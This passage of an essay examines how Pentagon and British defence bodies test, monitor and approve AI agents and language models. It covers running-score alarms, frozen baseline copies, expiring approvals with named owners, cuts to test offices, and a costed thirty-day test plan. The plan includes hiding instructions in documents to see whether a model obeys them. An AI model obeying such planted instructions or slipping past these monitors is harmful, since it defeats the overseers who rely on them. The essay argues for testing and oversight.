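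Suppose the score is zero when the staff find an error. The error raises the score to 1.10. Ten correct outputs lower it to 0.68, and a second error raises it to 1.78. After five more correct outputs and a third error, it is 2.67. Eight correct outputs lower it to 2.33, and a fourth error raises it to 3.43, which is above the limit and triggers the alarm after 27 outputs. If the four errors had been spread over 200 outputs, about what a 2% error rate would produce, the score would usually have fallen back to zero between them.

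With these settings, the alarm takes an average of about 110 checked outputs to go off after the error rate triples from 2% to 6%. If the rate stays at 2%, a false alarm occurs about once every 2,100 checked outputs. If staff check 20 outputs a day, the average delay is about five and a half days, and a false alarm occurs about every 15 weeks. An agent that produces 500 outputs a day will make about 165 errors during that delay, 110 more than it would have made at the old rate. Checking 100 outputs a day would cut the delay to about a day but increase false alarms to about one every three weeks.

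The test works only if the staff can recognise errors soon after they happen. They can check a summary against its sources the same day, but they may never find out whether a rejected plan would have worked. For outputs that staff can't check quickly, software can instead track the agent's behaviour, such as how many sources it consults or how often it repeats a search. A change in these figures is a reason to investigate, but it might be harmless.

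The baseline also has to stay fixed. Some monitoring tools keep updating their definition of normal behaviour, so an agent that gets slightly worse each week can gradually lower the baseline. One remedy that Richard and colleagues describe is to keep a frozen copy of the approved system, including its starting memory, and occasionally give it a sample of the inputs that the working system receives. The difference between the two shows how far the working system has moved since approval.

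### Expiry dates and named owners

Monitoring leaves some uncertainty. If the longest test lasted 12 hours, nobody will know how an agent behaves after a month of accumulated memory. Richard and colleagues propose managing this uncertainty by stating when each piece of evidence expires and who is responsible for what happens then. They draw on aviation and nuclear power, where operators must justify a system again as it ages or changes.

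For the agent that drafts supply plans, the conditions might look like this (the details are invented):

| Event | What expires | What the owner does |
|---|---|---|
| A session reaches 12 hours | Results for accuracy within a session | Clears the memory and starts a new session |
| Someone connects a seventh database | Results that depend on what the agent reads | Disconnects it until testers have repeated those tests |
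| The supplier replaces the model | Results for accuracy and variation | Keeps the old version until the new one passes |
| The running score reaches 3.3 | The claim of a 2% error rate | Suspends the agent and has its recent outputs checked |
| Ninety days pass | All results | Orders a new test or withdraws the agent |

The ninety-day period is a matter of judgement, and testers could lengthen it if the agent keeps passing. The other conditions follow directly from what the tests covered.

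The owner has to be a particular person with the authority to switch the agent off. If a committee or "the programme" is responsible, everyone can assume somebody else has dealt with the alarm. Officers change posts often, so each handover should include a list of the agents and their expiry dates.

Expiring approvals are harder to manage when there are many agents. A Pentagon intelligence security official outside the programme told Defense One that people across the department could now build their own agents, and that keeping track of how each one performs is a major challenge. If a command has 500 agents and each approval lasts 90 days, five or six approvals expire every day on average. Software could warn the owners in advance and disable any agent whose approval lapses. But disabling an agent during an operation could do harm, so the unit needs a way to work without it and should practise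 doing so.

### Can anyone afford this for a system that changes every month?

The obvious objection is that such a regime would make new models useless. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, has said that approvals to run software on the department's networks take up to 18 months, and that the department is reviewing them to speed them up (ExecutiveGov, *Cameron Stanley*, 2026). A system updated monthly would be 18 versions out of date after an 18-month wait. Wartime development moves even faster, and a unit with an urgent problem will not wait for 299 test runs. Vincent (2026), in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, reports that technical specialists at the US military's transport command built prototypes of dozens of apps during the war with Iran.

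The amount of retesting depends on which claims need new evidence. Replacing the model does not change the program that blocks forbidden actions, so testers only have to confirm that every action still reaches that program. Software can repeat the old tasks overnight and score everything that has a definite answer. Human judgement takes the most time. If experts need ten minutes to assess each path, 299 paths take about 50 hours, which a programme of any size can manage every month. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a thousand would take about 500 hours, or three people working full time for the month.

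Richard and colleagues suggest borrowing another way to reduce the work from medical device regulators. The US Food and Drug Administration lets a manufacturer describe a limited range of future changes in advance, along with the tests each must pass. A military programme could do the same for security fixes or small changes to the agent's instructions, and keep the full test for a new model or a new power to act.

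More money won't shorten every test. Testing how an agent behaves after two weeks of memory takes two weeks, however many copies run side by side. The unit can keep using the previous version in the meantime, so it would be two weeks behind the latest release but always have a version with current evidence. This works only if the supplier keeps the old version available, which the buyer should require in the contract. A programme that still can't keep up could accept updates every three months instead of every month, which would cut its testing by two-thirds, or give the agent a job in which its mistakes do less harm.

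## The thirty-day deployment rule and the offices that test

The Pentagon's AI strategy could oblige programmes to try to repeat their tests every month, which most would struggle to do. The Department of War (2026) issued the strategy on 9 January 2026 as a memorandum to senior officials and commanders. According to a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), its best-known rule requires the Pentagon's AI office to arrange with vendors for the latest models to be deployable within 30 days of public release. This must be a "primary procurement criterion" in future purchases.

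### What the rules require

Read strictly, the rule applies to suppliers, so a vendor could meet it by delivering a model on day 20 even if the unit that ordered it then spent three months testing it. Kane and Chaudhry nevertheless describe it as a requirement to adopt new models within 30 days, with the method left to later guidance, and the reporting rules give units a reason to treat it that way. The AI office has to report deployment speed to its under secretary every month. The strategy also calls for measures of how AI affects missions, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. But these measures won't capture errors that nobody notices, whereas the next monthly report will show a late deployment.

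The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive requirements that slow AI down, including test requirements, unless a law imposes them. One such law requires the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads the Pentagon's independent test office, to approve the operational test plans of major acquisition programmes, as GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) explains. A language model that summarises reports will rarely be a programme of that size, so its test requirements are more likely to come from department policy, which the board can waive, or from guidance, which is generally optional.

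In June 2026 President Trump used the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) to set AI rules for all the national security agencies. Under assurance, one of its four pillars, agencies must test the AI they adopt and ensure that it is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines reliability as the ability to "perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". A tester can't apply that definition until somebody has written down the requirement and the conditions for a particular use. Robustness also covers performance outside the intended conditions, so an agency that tests a model only within those conditions would have evidence of reliability but not of robustness.

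Two other provisions would help testers. The first requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can materially modify an AI system that a mission depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. If they enforce this, a vendor can't quietly replace a system after it has been tested. The second gave the defence secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing AI. The president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director review the methods before publication, and some may stay classified.

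Kane and Chaudhry object that NSPM-11 requires new models to be deployed within a month and doesn't identify an office responsible for assurance. The deadline comes from the January strategy and doesn't appear in the memorandum's public text. That text names the officials who must produce the test methods, but not an office that must carry out the tests. Their complaint about funding is better supported. The memorandum directs no money to assurance, and it makes a proposed AI test range depend on funding from Congress.

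### The offices that oversee the tests

Congress created the operational test office in 1983, after rifles had malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun called the Sergeant York had failed its tests. The office reports directly to the defence secretary and to Congress, so that the people who judge a weapon don't work for the people who buy it. In May 2025 Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff and drop any function the law did not require, which he expected to save $300 million a year. He said a review had found redundant work that slowed the delivery of the best systems, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

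GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives the number of authorised civilian posts before and after the order. The totals here are sums of its rows:

| Authorised civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Land warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| All other posts | 60 | 21 | 31 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Breaking Defense, also citing GAO, gives a higher starting figure of 126 posts, 106 of them filled. Both counts fall to 30 in June 2025. Staffing has since partly recovered, with the cyber team almost back to its old size but the land team barely larger.

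The office's oversight list shrank too, from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some of the removed programmes had ended or merged with others, so the fall overstates the loss of oversight. Dividing the list by the posts in the table gives about 3.8 programmes per post in January 2026, up from 3.0 before the cuts. An office could probably handle the increase if the right specialists had stayed, but staff told GAO that they were now responsible for more programmes, for programmes in fields they didn't know, or for both. They also thought that weapons were more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. Staff who have just lost most of their colleagues may be pessimistic, but they are best placed to know which programmes lack a competent reviewer.

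The gap is widest for programmes on the "middle tier of acquisition", a fast track for prototypes and urgent equipment. In fiscal year 2024 the office received $10.6 million to oversee more of them. By February 2026 its list included 15 of roughly 110, according to GAO figures in Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Staff worried that the armed services could choose the fast track to avoid tests, though GAO does not say that this has happened. The services also have their own test organisations, which may well have tested many of the other programmes, but the independent office isn't checking that work. The figures also don't measure how many AI tools for analysts are independently tested, because the list covers weapon programmes.

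Outsiders can also see less of the test office's work than before. In an August 2026 letter to Hegseth, members of the congressional armed services committees said that all the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). They also argued that he had not requested enough money for the office to do its job, as the 2026 defence authorisation act requires. The signatories strongly oppose the cuts, and they quote a former Trump official who warned that the office could not do everything the law required with "a couple of handfuls of people".

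The second office, the Responsible AI Division, has a narrower job. It is part of the Pentagon's AI office and is supposed to speed up adoption by building trust through assessment, testing and monitoring. In February 2026 only three of its ten authorised posts were filled, according to GAO findings reported in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). The department reported 378 uses of AI that month. Individual commands and agencies are supposed to do most of the work, but they would go to the division for help. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still incomplete. A council where commands could compare problems had stopped meeting for most of a year, partly because the division was busy writing guidance on generative AI.

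GAO also surveyed officials from ten AI projects. Six had identified risks in using their systems in operations. Four said their projects' requirements didn't align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Results from ten selected projects can't be generalized to all 378, and some of the ten were at an early stage. Still, a team that doesn't know whether monitoring will happen probably hasn't budgeted for it. The principles come from a memorandum, not a binding instruction, so a project can depart from them without a waiver.

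### What delay costs, and what use can teach

Hegseth and his officials regard delay as a danger in itself. In Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said that barriers such as test and evaluation are now "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". Until a better model arrives, analysts keep making the mistakes the old one causes. Commercial models also go out of date quickly. If a vendor replaces a model after four months and testing takes three, the unit has the current version for only one month. NSPM-11 contains a similar complaint about agencies whose staff have weaker models at work than the public has at home.

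Advocates of speed also expect to learn from use. The strategy tells the department to "weaponize learning speed", according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The article also describes GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give the department's three million personnel access to commercial models. That many people will try things no test designer would think of. Andrew Mapes, the AI office's acting deputy head, says in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that placing the office under the research and engineering chief has let it move much faster. Kane and Chaudhry criticize the thirty-day rule but agree that the Pentagon was right to remove many of the old barriers.

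They doubt that the department has built anything to replace those barriers. By mid-August, they write, it had missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects and had said nothing about the projects' status. They also argue that skipping tests can slow adoption, because people stop using a tool after it fails in ways nobody warned them about. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that users need testing to learn what a system is good at, so they can decide when to rely on it.

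GAO rejects the idea that testing is the main cause of late weapons. The Pentagon expected its 79 major programmes to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, up from 10 years for a similar group in 2019. Programme officials often blame delays on problems found in testing, but GAO found in earlier audits that many programmes had started with unrealistic plans, which the tests then exposed. It recommends involving testers from the start and testing in short cycles with feedback from users. GAO and Hegseth both want users to try early versions, so their positions are closer than the tone of the debate suggests. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, but the members of Congress wrote in August that it had not yet carried out any of them.

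The two sides disagree about which evidence must be gathered before a model is used and which can be gathered during use. Suppose a unit's current model gets 10% of its 200 daily answers wrong. A new model will probably get only 6% wrong, but there is a one-in-ten chance that it handles the unit's material badly and gets 40% wrong. A 30-day test would show which error rate applies.

If the unit skips the test and the model is sound, it avoids eight errors a day for 30 days, or 240 in all. If the model is bad, the unit suffers 60 extra errors a day for the D days that it takes users to notice and go back to the old model. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives:

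expected errors avoided by skipping the test = 0.9 × 240 − 0.1 × 60 × D = 216 − 6D

Skipping the test is better if users would notice the problem within 36 days. They would surely notice garbled place names by the end of the first morning. But if the model leaves important reports out of its summaries, they may never notice, because readers don't see what is missing. Using the model reveals very little about such errors, so the test has to come first. It also has to come first where a single error does irreversible harm, since the formula weights all errors equally. A shorter test is easier to justify. If it took 10 days, skipping it would be better only if users noticed the problem within 12.

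The other disagreement is about who may decide to go ahead without the evidence. Since August 2025 the AI office has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering, whose organisation also houses the team that waives requirements and oversees developmental testing across the department. One official is therefore responsible for the speed of deployment, exemptions from test requirements and the adequacy of the early tests. This arrangement can settle disputes quickly, as Hegseth wanted, but nobody in it has a strong reason to say no. The operational test office is outside it, but has lost about half of its civilian posts.

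### Britain's risk owners

British policy gives the decision to whoever will be answerable for the consequences. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), which applies to all the ministry's staff, says that confidence in an AI system must be "commensurate with the reliance placed upon it". An official called the risk owner must judge, throughout the system's life, whether the evidence justifies that confidence. When events move too fast to gather good evidence, the risk owner must understand the remaining uncertainty and explain it to everyone involved in operating the system.

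The evidence has to cover the conditions in which the system will work. If the ministry buys a civilian robot or vehicle, it must identify how military conditions differ from those the product was designed for, test how far performance drops, and consider what an enemy might do. For software that advises people, the ministry should identify alternative sources of the same information, because these show how much the software influences decisions. Documents and images produced with the help of AI must be labelled as such. Where the risk is high, the person who acts on them should be able to find out how the AI was developed, used and tested.

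These demands grow with the risk. The policy doesn't cover low-risk output from ordinary office software, such as Microsoft's Copilot, but does cover object recognition in surveillance imagery and tools that suggest courses of action. If the risk from a component is major or worse, officials should record why they chose AI over existing technology and get agreement at the appropriate level. A programme that can't meet a requirement may adapt it, but must assess and manage the extra risk this creates.

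Under that last rule, when a British programme departs from a requirement, somebody has to manage the missing evidence as a risk. The American board can simply remove the requirement, according to Holland & Knight's summary of the January strategy. The immediate result may be the same, but in the British case a later investigator should be able to find out who accepted the gap and why.

JSP 936 also has weaknesses. It deliberately provides no scale of dependability, so one risk owner could accept 50 successful trials for a tool that another would reject after 500. This flexibility is sensible for a policy that covers everything from personnel software to autonomous vehicles, but it makes decisions hard to compare. A risk owner under pressure to deliver a system also has an incentive to accept thin evidence. The policy requires people with delegated authority to be competent and properly resourced,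 which depends on the same scarce specialists the Pentagon lacks.

### A thirty-day test of one model

To estimate how much evidence a risk owner or an American commander could have by day 30, suppose a new language model is tested on a single task, summarising a file of about ten intelligence reports in half a page. The claim to test is that fewer than 5% of its summaries contain a serious error. Before anyone sees the model's output, experts define a serious error as one that would change what the reader does next, such as naming the wrong unit or omitting the one report that contradicts the rest.

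By the first section's formula, 59 files without a serious error would support the claim with 95% confidence. But a good model with a true error rate of 2% would pass that test only 30% of the time. A test of 300 files that allows up to eight serious errors also supports the claim with at least 95% confidence, and the good model would pass it 85% of the time. The plan below uses 300 files and assumes working times that an agency would need to check against its own experience:

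| Work | Trials | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|
| Write the claim, the definition of a serious error and the pass mark | – | 30 |
| Two experts separately list the essential facts in each file, at 30 minutes each | 300 files | 300 |
| Settle disagreements between them | about 60 files | 30 |
| Two graders mark summaries from the new model and the current one, at 10 minutes each | 600 summaries | 200 |
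| Twelve analysts each summarise 10 files with the new model and 10 without it, at 30 minutes a file | 240 summaries | 120 |
| Two graders mark the analysts' summaries | 240 summaries | 80 |
| Hide instructions in documents and check whether the model obeys them | 300 attempts | 40 |
| Write the report | – | 20 |
| **Total** | | **820** |

An expert who spends six hours a day on the test for 20 working days contributes 120 hours, so the whole plan needs about seven people for the month. The work in the first three rows takes 360 hours and doesn't depend on the model, so if the agency completes it before the release, four people can do the remaining 460 hours within the thirty days. The agency can also reuse most of the files for the next model, provided it keeps them hidden from vendors and replaces some each time. A common harness could run the models overnight, but the pace would still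 be limited by how much time people who understand the reports can spend on the test.

If the new model makes six serious errors and the current one makes 15, all on different files, the difference just reaches the usual standard for ruling out chance (z = 9/√21 = 1.96). A smaller improvement would not settle whether the new model is better. The test with analysts can detect only larger differences. A fall from 24 serious errors in 120 summaries without the model to 12 in 120 with it would be fairly convincing, but a fall from 18 to 12 could easily be chance, and differences between individual analysts make both comparisons less certain. If none of the 300 hidden instructions works, testers can rule out a success rate of 1% or higher for attacks of that kind.

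The 300 files also have to describe separate events. If they came from 60 events with five files each, and results for files from the same event had a correlation of 0.3, they would count as only about 136 independent files, and eight errors would be too many to support the claim.

Testers couldn't produce some of the other evidence by day 30, however well organised they were. To rule out a serious error rate of one summary per thousand, they would need 2,995 files without a serious error. At the same working times, preparing and grading those files would take about 4,000 hours, or 33 people for the month. Testers can't score a forecast about the next six months until those months have passed. If the model runs inside an agent with memory, the test won't show how it behaves after longer use, which is one reason to give its approval an expiry date. Passing a test on summaries also wouldn't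 show that the model can judge whether a source is lying.

So a commander with a good result on day 30 could reasonably let analysts use the model to summarise similar files, with the originals at hand, but not to nominate targets. A commander without a result could keep the current model for another two weeks, or let a few analysts try the new one on work that they check in full. The trial would collect evidence from use while limiting the harm, and those who favour speed and those who favour testing could both accept it.

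Not all of the department's 378 uses of AI need the full test, since many don't involve a language model and many others carry little risk. Repeating the test for all of them would take about 174,000 hours, or 1,450 people working for a month, every time a model changed. Even if only 20 uses were important enough for the full test, it would take about 77 experts working for a month, and the division that is supposed to advise on testing had three people.
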